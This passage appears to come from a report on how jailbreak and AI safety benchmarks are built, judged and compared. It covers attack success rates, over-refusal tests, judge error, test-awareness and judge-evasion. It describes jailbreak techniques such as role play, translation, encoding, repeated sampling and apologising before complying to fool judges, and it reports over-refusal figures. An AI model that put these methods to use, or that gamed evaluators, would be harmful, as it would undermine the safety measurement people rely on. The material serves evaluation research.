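| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

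Without an attack, the rates for the 11 hazards range from under 2% to over 20%. Under attack, they all fall between about 15% and 23%. Maple and colleagues' explanation is that the attacks disguise requests so that systems no longer recognise them, which matters most for the requests that systems refuse most reliably. That is plausible, but errors by the judge could produce a similar pattern. If the judge mistakes a fairly constant share of oddly formatted answers for harmful ones, the rates for all hazards will move towards the same value. The rates without an attack are also based on small samples. Eight systems each answered 24 requests per hazard, which gives 192 answers, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three answers.

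The judge's mistakes are a serious problem. On answers that people had labelled, it marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would have marked at least 37.9% of the answers given under attack as unsafe, even if all were harmless, but it marked only 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, so nobody can use their error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They consider the relative grades more reliable because all the systems share the same judge, though its errors may not affect each system equally.

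Some kinds of attack worked much better than others. Role play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer inside a structure such as a form did so 32.8% of the time. Encoded text, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Encoding may have done badly because some models could not decode the request, in which case it might work better on more capable models.

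MLCommons publishes results for each hazard and attack category only as averages over all eight systems. It thinks figures for individual systems on topics such as child sexual exploitation should have proper margins of error, which it can't yet calculate. Authorised auditors can see the full records.

The test is also limited to single messages, and a model that resists those may fail in a longer conversation. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares the two for 15 models. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with one message to 24.68% over several turns, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points in the longer conversations, so a single-turn score can't simply be adjusted upwards to estimate the multi-turn one.

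### Guarding against models that refuse everything

Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an early test of over-refusal, whose 450 prompts pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are dangerous. The test is now marked as saturated, like the direct version of HarmBench.

OR-Bench (2024) made such tests much larger by automating them. Its researchers had a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that kept some of the alarming vocabulary. A panel of other models removed any that still seemed harmful. This produced about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a subset of about 1,000 that even good models tended to refuse. The researchers added 600 harmful prompts, since a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The method needs little human labor, but a model loses marks if it refuses a borderline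 prompt that the panel classified as harmless.

*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. Its results show that testing only the harmful prompts can be misleading. Of the four models below, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused far more harmless requests than the others.

| Model | Average risk score (0–100) | Over-refusal score (0–100) |
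|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The choice between Claude and o1 depends on how much a user minds each kind of error. A security team might accept Claude's extra refusals, while a chemistry teacher would probably prefer o1.

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 to measure both kinds of error with one number. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of public tests: FORTRESS, OR-Bench, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse requests that use common jailbreak techniques. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of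 harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

Giving refusals more weight makes sense for this index because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons and child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. But any single score depends on how answering harmful requests is weighed against refusing harmless ones, and the score alone doesn't show that weighting. If a score were a simple weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. So would a model that answered every harmless request and half of the harmful ones. Readers would need the separate rates for harmful and harmless requests to distinguish the useless model from the dangerous one.

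Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, which may include filters. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker can get from each model. It doesn't show which model has better refusal training, since a filter may account for a commercial model's score. It also doesn't show how safe an open-weight model would be in a product with added filters.

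### Why benchmarks age

A public benchmark becomes less informative after its release, partly because its requests end up in training data. Developers may train on them deliberately to improve refusals, or collect them by accident along with other web text. Either way, the model may learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer in general. Developers can also tune a model to satisfy a public judge. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a study of how benchmarks fail, as finding that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity".

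Their own benchmark is partly exposed to this, because its 264 requests come from a public practice set, although the disguised versions are secret. If a model had learned to refuse the plain requests but was no better at resisting the attacks, its baseline would improve and, perversely, its Resilience Gap would grow.

New attacks keep appearing. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that someone usually has to read each new paper, adapt its code and check the results before a benchmark can include the attack, which takes weeks or months. In their presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, they cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks misses attacks published after its release, so a model's score can stay the same while the model becomes easier to break.

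Providers also update models and filters without notice, so an old score may describe a version that is no longer available. Even one setting can make a large difference. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn attack success rate by almost 45 percentage points. Testers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but hosting companies still change what they offer. MLCommons lost two of its ten chosen systems this way before it could finish testing.

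Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. Benchmark requests make this fairly easy because they tend to state a harmful purpose in one blunt sentence, whereas a real attacker has good reason to hide it. A model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a test may still help someone who asks more naturally, so its score would overstate its safety in use. Removing the benchmark from the training data would not fully solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a request it has never seen. MLCommons may in future measure separately how often systems refuse because of a jailbreak's form and how often because of the request inside it.

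### Keeping the requests private

Keeping a benchmark secret is the most direct way to prevent training on it. FORTRESS has a public and a private set of prompts. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public set was probably trained on those prompts or very similar ones.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, keeps all of its benchmark items private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes one benchmark for help with chemical weapons and another for biological weapons, each covering 54 models. Both use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and report the chance that one attempt succeeds. These were the scores of three models released in November 2026:

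| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The attack success rates are low, and all three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry. On the chemical test, an attempt against Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely to succeed as one against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, these rates are for single attempts, and a determined attacker will try more than once. FAR.AI avoids this problem by ranking models by the cost of jailbreaking them reliably, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains.

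Keeping a benchmark private makes its mistakes harder to find. Because some benchmarks' lists of requests were public, Chouldechova and colleagues could show that some of the requests were not really harmful. With a private benchmark, outsiders have to trust the organization that wrote it, unless it opens its records to auditors, as MLCommons does. Testing a commercial model through its provider's service also means sending the provider the private prompts, which it may be able to store. MLCommons avoided this by leaving such models out. A tester who wants to cover the most capable models has to accept some risk of leaks and replace the requests from time to time.

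### Adding attacks as they appear

Jailbreak Foundry is designed to shorten the delay between publishing an attack and testing models with it. One AI agent reads a paper and writes a detailed plan of the attack, a second turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code line by line and returns it for correction. If the attack's inventors have released their code, the agents use it to fill in details that the paper leaves out. The process takes an average of 28 minutes per attack.

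Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, eight of them from the paper alone. They ran each one on the original paper's dataset and target, using the same judge where practical. The success rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points, with individual attacks ranging from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. On average, the rates were only 0.26 points higher than published, because overshoots and undershoots largely cancelled out.

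The procedure also favours high rates, because attacks that fell more than 10 points short of their published rate received another round of repairs, while those that overshot did not. The largest overshoot came from an attack that hides key words and asks the target to fill them in. Its rate rose from a published 68% to 88%, partly because the new version had better retries. A stronger attack is fine for measuring robustness, but it differs slightly from the one in the paper.

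Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks made with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, and for one complicated attack the difference was almost 49 points. A tester who builds an attack from its description and gets a low success rate may therefore have built it badly, so the low rate does not establish that the target is robust.

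MLCommons had more trouble reproducing the published success rates and could not match some of them. This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues' results, because they tried to recreate the original conditions, while MLCommons ran old attacks on newer models with a different judge. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge, they found that an attack's success rate depends heavily on the target model.

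GPT-5.1 had an average attack success rate of 29.5%, but six of the attacks never worked on it and one worked 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was the most robust model on average, at 9.13%, and fully resisted half of the attacks, but one attack, which has the model piece together a scrambled request before answering it, succeeded 82% of the time. The other 29 results don't make the model any safer from an attacker who knows about that one. MLCommons also found GPT-OSS-120B fairly resistant, with a gap of 3.3 points, but it does not publish results for each attack on each system, so readers can't tell whether one attack worked far more often than the average there too.

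The most effective type of attack also varied between models. Disguising a request as code or another formal structure worked 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-4, attacks that used the model's replies to improve the next attempt succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that tried many variants. On GPT-5.1, the rates were 26.8% and 50.9%, respectively. A benchmark with only a few attacks could therefore rank models differently depending on which attacks it includes.

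Jailbreak Foundry keeps the attacks up to date, but its standard comparison still uses the AdvBench requests from 2023, which developers have had years to train on. It covers only text attacks that don't need access to a model's weights, and developers can prepare for these too because they have all been published. Its agents also read papers and code written by strangers, and Fang and colleagues warn that an author could plant instructions there to influence what the agents build.

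## Who decides whether an attack succeeded, and how often are they wrong?

A benchmark run can produce thousands of answers, so testers usually let a program decide which ones count as successes. The choice of program can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. On 50 requests and three small open models, the attack success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that followed detailed grading instructions. The team had no human labels to show which judge was most accurate. But when they reviewed 50 answers from Vicuna, one of the models, with one answer per request, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

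### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the answer as a success if it finds none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses this method for its main results, with a list of 30 phrases and a minimum length of ten characters. The method is free and instant, so the study could score about 215,000 answers. The study also reports a language model's verdicts. Phrase matching mostly errs by counting too many successes, because it includes gibberish, off-topic answers and refusals whose wording is not on the list. It also misses successes when a model apologises and then complies.

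HarmBench uses a classifier built from Llama 2 13B and trained on labelled examples. It checks the answer against the request to determine whether the answer is an example of the harmful behaviour. It is most reliable on answers that resemble its training examples, and it tends to flag some harmless answers. Moderation filters are also classifiers, but they check for harmful content in general, so they may flag insults that don't answer the request and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language.

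Many testers instead ask a general-purpose model to grade the answers. This needs no training, and the tester can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. But the verdicts depend heavily on the model and the prompt's wording. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges often go by overall impression. A neat list of steps can mislead them even if no step has useful content, and so can text left over from the jailbreak's role play. A model may also refuse to grade. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in most of their judge, its verdicts changed a great deal because GPT-4.1 repeatedly refused to process the harmful text.

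A case-by-case rubric lists what a successful answer to one request would contain. The judge only has to check whether those things are there, which takes less skill than assessing harm in general. Errors typically occur when the rubric leaves out a harmful answer that its writer didn't think of. Writing a rubric for every request is also slow, and for the most dangerous requests the rubric would itself be a partial set of instructions.

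### Why an answer that isn't a refusal may be useless

Many papers before *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. One had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this and got mostly vague or incoherent answers. The earlier paper's example of bomb-making instructions had been cut short, and GPT-4's full answers contained nothing an attacker could use.

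To calculate StrongREJECT's score, a language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the program calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer with 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5.

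To check this, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate answers that four models gave to 60 harmful requests under 17 jailbreaks. One of the models had no safety training, which ensured that some answers would be truly harmful. The team compared the median human rating for each of 1,361 answers with the scores from several automated judges. In the table, a positive error means the judge overestimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation shows how well the judge's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks matched the human ranking, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

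| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with its rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching overestimated harm by almost half the scale's range. Worse, it tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so a researcher relying on it could have mistaken the less useful attacks for the best ones.

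Souly and colleagues attribute part of the inflation to a side effect of jailbreaks. In two experiments, rewriting prompts with jailbreak techniques made models significantly worse at answering them, which suggests that an attack can overcome a model's refusal and reduce its competence at the same time. Nikolić and colleagues later named this loss the "jailbreak tax". They trained models to refuse questions in subjects where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and biology, and then tested whether jailbreaks recovered correct answers. Scoring these answers doesn't require judging harm. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that maths and biology questions may not represent what criminals ask for. An attack could spoil a long calculation and still leave a model able to write a good phishing email, so the tax probably varies with the task.

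### How a judge's errors change the score

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one, and the two errors push the score in opposite directions. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If each goal gets one attempt and the true success rate is *a*, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

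expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two targets (*a* = 0.5), and the judge classifies 80% of each target's answers correctly. The judge might still make different mistakes on each target.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |
| Target B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

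Target B appears much easier to break, although both targets are equally vulnerable. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge scores every model and is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a real example in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made that error with other models.

Testers can correct the score if they know the judge's error rates. They take a random sample of answers from each target, have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and work out the TPR and FPR. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

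*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For target A, this is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. For target B, it is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), also 50%.

Each target needs its own labelled sample. If the tester pooled the samples and used the average rates (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23) for both targets, the corrected scores would be 38% and 62%, further apart than before. The correction is also imprecise with small samples. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled answers from target A, the corrected score would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. If the judge is close to guessing, its TPR and FPR are almost equal, so the denominator approaches zero and the correction becomes useless.

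Some papers correct the ASR more simply by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful answers that the judge missed. For target A it gives 38%, which is further from the true rate of 50% than the uncorrected 46%. Dividing the 38% by the TPR, also called recall, gives 50%.

False alarms matter most when a model is robust. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time, a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will report a success rate of almost 6%, and about 85% of the answers it flags will be harmless. Repeated attempts make this worse. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, and a best-of-100 test would then count the attack as a success.

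### How the judges did in recent audits

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared HarmBench's classifier with three general models on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. These labellers rated about 45% of the answers harmful. The table's last column shows the success rate each judge would have reported, as implied by its precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share it would call harmful |
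|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A paper could therefore have used the same answers to report either an alarming attack or a harmless failure. Multiplying by precision would bring the classifier's figure close to the true value, but it would lower the general models' figures, which are already too low.

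Gao then added harmless text around answers that each judge had correctly flagged. Placing one sentence of refusal before the harmful text reversed between 39% and 88% of the general models' verdicts. The classifier's verdicts almost never changed. However, Gao used the classifier's weights to search for a 20-token string that would make it label a harmful answer safe, and succeeded in 21 of 30 cases. Two people checked 80 of the reversed verdicts and, after discussing their disagreements, agreed that all 80 answers still contained the harmful content.

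These results don't show that trained classifiers are always better. The general models were small, and Gao tried only one grading prompt. The answers also came from the dataset that the HarmBench team built to validate its own classifier.

That classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The team used five attack methods, including plain requests, to put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models. People labelled 6,642 answers that the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The team then tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests.

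This is partly due to how the team selected the answers. Most attacks end in an obvious refusal, which almost any judge can recognise, and the team left these out because labelling them would have used up its budget. The judges would have scored higher on a typical set of answers. Still, an ASR counts the answers that a judge flags, so errors on the doubtful cases can distort it a lot even if the judge handles every refusal correctly.

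An attack that makes many attempts can also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a success. One method in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request with random changes to the spelling. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 harmless answers would yield about ten false successes. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the team multiplied it by the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The team recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

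The four judges tended to make the same mistakes, so using them as a panel is not an easy solution. For some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed at roughly 54%.

Security teams that use automated scanners face similar problems. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for keywords. The team ran 25 kinds of attack on three models and had both Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 assess the answers. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of the answers for 22 of the 25 attacks, and on more than half of the answers for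 six.

To compare the judges, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2's verdicts on those 22 attacks as reference labels. Grok's verdicts matched them 89% of the time and those of Garak's own judges 72%, although the fixed rules did better on four attacks. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. The reference labels are therefore fairly good, but any mistake that Grok and GPT-5.2 both make would count in Grok's favour.

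The team also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculated this from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so a score would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way. In practice, some would cancel out. Replacing all the built-in judges with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that had cost about $15, so many users could afford better judging.

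### Judges that break the task into parts

Several teams have tried to improve judges by giving them narrower questions. For *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that existing methods lacked criteria for individual cases. They wrote guidelines for each request in their benchmark, which reduced the variance between judges by at least 76.03%. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), a judge with these guidelines needs little more than the ability to read and pick out information. Greater agreement makes results easier to reproduce, but the panel in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that judges can agree and still be wrong. The guidelines also have to be correct, and the 2025 version of *GuidedBench* warns that publishing detailed ones could be risky.

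JADES has a language model write the criteria. It splits a harmful request into at most five weighted sub-questions, removes irrelevant sentences from the answer and matches the rest to the sub-questions. It then scores the answer to each sub-question from 0 to 1 and adds up the weighted scores. In one example, a model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a list of baking ingredients and some vague advice on assembly. The materials (weight 0.35) and detonation (0.20) scored 0, and the assembly (0.45) scored 0.25, for a total of 0.1125. JADES counts any total up to 0.25 as a failure, so it correctly judged that the attack had failed, even though the answer looked like compliance.

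Chu and colleagues tested JADES on 400 answers that people had labelled as failed, partially successful or successful. When partial successes counted as successes, JADES agreed with the people 98.5% of the time. With all three categories, agreement fell to 86.3%, mainly because JADES marked 48 of the 117 full successes as partial. The team then used JADES to re-examine earlier attacks, including one called LAA, whose success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo was 93% with JailbreakBench's judge and 69% with JADES. Full successes accounted for only 14 of those 69 percentage points, and the rest were partial successes that would have given an attacker incomplete help.

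JailMeter first extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the request. One agent checks whether the extract is relevant and another whether it is concise, and their comments guide the next attempt at extraction. A final agent counts the attack as successful only if the extract fully answers the request. JailMeter judged 97.27% of 330 labelled answers correctly. Only 73 of the answers were successful attacks, so a program that always said "failed" would have scored about 78%. One earlier judge in the same comparison got exactly that score and found none of the successes, while JailMeter found 94.52% of them. All the answers came from one model, GPT-4o mini.

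In both cases, the inventors had tested their judge on a dataset they built themselves. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reran JADES, JailMeter and four other judges on both datasets, using the same open model for every judge that needed one. JADES came first on both, with 92.3% accuracy on its own dataset and 95.2% on JailMeter's. This is good evidence that JADES works beyond its original setting, although it made about five times as many mistakes on its own dataset as Chu and colleagues had reported. JailMeter scored below both JADES and StrongREJECT on its own dataset.

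How well the StrongREJECT rubric detects successful attacks depends heavily on the model that does the grading. When JailMeter's team ran the rubric with GPT-4o mini, it found only about 26% of the successes. Mu's scores for the same rubric on the same dataset imply that it found at least 74%. To show how accurate a judge was, a tester would therefore have to name the grading model as well as the rubric, and check the combination against labelled answers.

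Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SceneJailEval* that the criteria for judging an attack's success should depend on the kind of harm. Accuracy matters when someone asks how to commit a violent crime, but hate speech can do harm without being accurate. Their judge sorts each request into one of 14 categories and applies different criteria to each category. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.917 on the team's own dataset.

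### When people disagree

Every accuracy figure above treats human labels as the truth, but people also make mistakes and disagree. Three annotators labelled each answer in the JADES dataset, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In Gao's check, the two annotators disagreed on five of 80 answers. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one annotator, as it had the automated judges.

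Some disagreements come from the definition of success, and a judge that is accurate under one definition can look unreliable under another. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Chu and colleagues asked whether an answer would achieve what the attacker wanted. A confident recipe with the wrong ingredients would count as a success only under the first definition. That definition is reasonable for testing whether safety training holds, while the second is a better measure of the danger to the public.

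Judging whether an answer is truly dangerous may require an expert. StrongREJECT avoided this problem by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. Chu and colleagues added a fact-checking step, which raised accuracy by more than ten points, to 97%, on 50 questions with reference answers from Wikipedia. Neither approach would work for a new method of making a pathogen more dangerous, because the information needed to check the answer should not be easy to find. An ordinary annotator could mistake a fluent but useless laboratory protocol for a serious threat, or overlook one correct detail in a clumsy answer.

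Published checks with specialist graders seem to be rare. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. From their labels, the team estimated that its judge flagged 12% of harmless conversations and missed 15% of harmful ones, and concluded that its success rates were accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. But by the formula above, the error depends on the true success rate, so no single margin fits every target. The error stays within 2.5 points only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. If attacks really succeeded 10% of the time, the measured rate would be about 19%.

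### Defences that share the judge's blind spots

Developers often build defences from the same kinds of model that testers use as judges, so a judge can miss the same harmful answers as the filter being tested. Llama Guard, for example, was designed to filter chatbots' inputs and outputs, and a version of it was one of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks produce harmful answers and a filter blocks 45 of them. If the tester's judge is the same classifier, it will also miss the remaining five, and the measured ASR will be zero. A judge that recognised 90% of harmful answers, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, would find four or five of them.

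Training can have a similar effect. Rewarding a model whenever a judge labels its answers safe may teach it to refuse, or only to write harmful answers that the judge doesn't detect. Gao's experiment suggests that a model could do this simply by learning to apologise before complying, which would lead many general-purpose judges to label its harmful answers safe. Its measured ASR would fall, but its answers would be just as useful to an attacker.

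Other defences could make a judge overestimate harm, leading a tester to mistake a successful defence for a failure. One called Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce incoherent text when it would otherwise give a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that this might confuse judges further, but it doesn't test any defences. It also cites earlier work in which models gave deliberately useless answers that sounded harmful enough to fool a classifier.

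Tests of agents can avoid some of these problems, because a program can check whether an agent carried out a forbidden action. When the output is text, testers should use a judge that was not used to build the defence or guide the attack. They also need new human labels for the defended model's answers, because the defence may have changed the kinds of answer that the judge gets wrong.

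## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if a perfect judge scored the responses behind both. One tester may have allowed more attempts, used easier requests or tested too few of them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons fail for reasons like these, and set out the conditions a comparison must meet to support a conclusion about safety.

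### What the percentage estimates

An ASR is calculated from the responses a tester collected, but people use it to draw conclusions about requests and responses that nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat it as an estimate of the probability that an attacker achieves a randomly drawn goal. The threat model, which for them includes the definition of success, determines this probability.

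Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attack success rates (ASRs) to comparing survival rates in a medical trial, where 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% were a two-year survival rate and the 40% a three-year rate, nobody would conclude that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part. Comparing ASRs likewise requires two probabilities that are worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence. It also requires measurement validity, meaning that each ASR soundly measures the probability it is meant to measure.

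Running the same test twice doesn't guarantee either of these, because a developer may have trained the model on the benchmark between the two runs. Tests also don't have to be identical to be valid. Someone measuring toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, but could still apply one definition of toxicity to both.

### One response against 392

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its tokens. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG, the gradient-guided search that Zou and colleagues had released with AdvBench. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

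Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the attack counted as successful if the judge found that response harmful. GCG optimized a string of tokens for 500 steps per request, then collected one response. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 31% is based on one response per request.

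If each response has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one success in *K* responses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 98%, so an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 can look almost perfect. Llama 2 is old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that chooses its tokens partly at random. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using strings from its 500 steps.

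They then checked whether the settings themselves made Llama 2 less safe. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, using the 7B and 13B versions. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one.

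Temperature can change the best-of-49 rate without changing the one-shot rate. Suppose two requests have success chances of 40% and 0% at a low temperature, and 35% and 5% at a high one. The one-shot rate is 20% at both temperatures. The best-of-49 rate is 50% at the low temperature, because the second request never succeeds, and about 96% at the high one.

### Asking the same question again

If repetition alone can raise an ASR this much, an elaborate jailbreak should at least do better than repeating the plain request. In 2024, Junjie Chu and others compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, giving each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline without a jailbreak had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of that study's 160 published requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.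 In the original comparison, the best jailbreak, LAA, had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable either. Fifty tries also give a judge 50 chances to mark a failed attack as a success. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that most of the 17 jailbreaks added much on this model.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They gave Llama 2 7B plain requests from AdvBench, 50 in all, and none succeeded when they collected one response to each. When they collected 100 responses to each, a language model grading by StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the other responses were incoherent or off topic, and a judge that only checked for refusal phrases put the rate at 100%.

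Their work also includes a case where two attacks swapped rank when the number of allowed attempts changed. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of fiction, by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception led by 50 points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

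Testers can avoid some of these problems by recording every attempt. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a request succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With two successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 19%. A tester can calculate this for several values of *k* and compare two attacks at the same one. The formula requires repeated attempts that don't learn from each other. *Cortex*, a technical report on coding agents, makes the related point that a multi-step adaptive attack is one trial with its own budget, and not a set of separate attacks (*Cortex* (2026) applies this to its own success rates).

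### Different percentages from the same results

An ASR depends on how the tester combines results, as well as on the number of attempts. Suppose a tester tries three jailbreak templates on each of four requests. Template A works on requests 1 and 2, template B on requests 2 and 3, and template C on request 4. The ASR is 42% over all attempts (five of 12 succeed), 50% for the best single template, and 100% if a request counts as broken when any template works.

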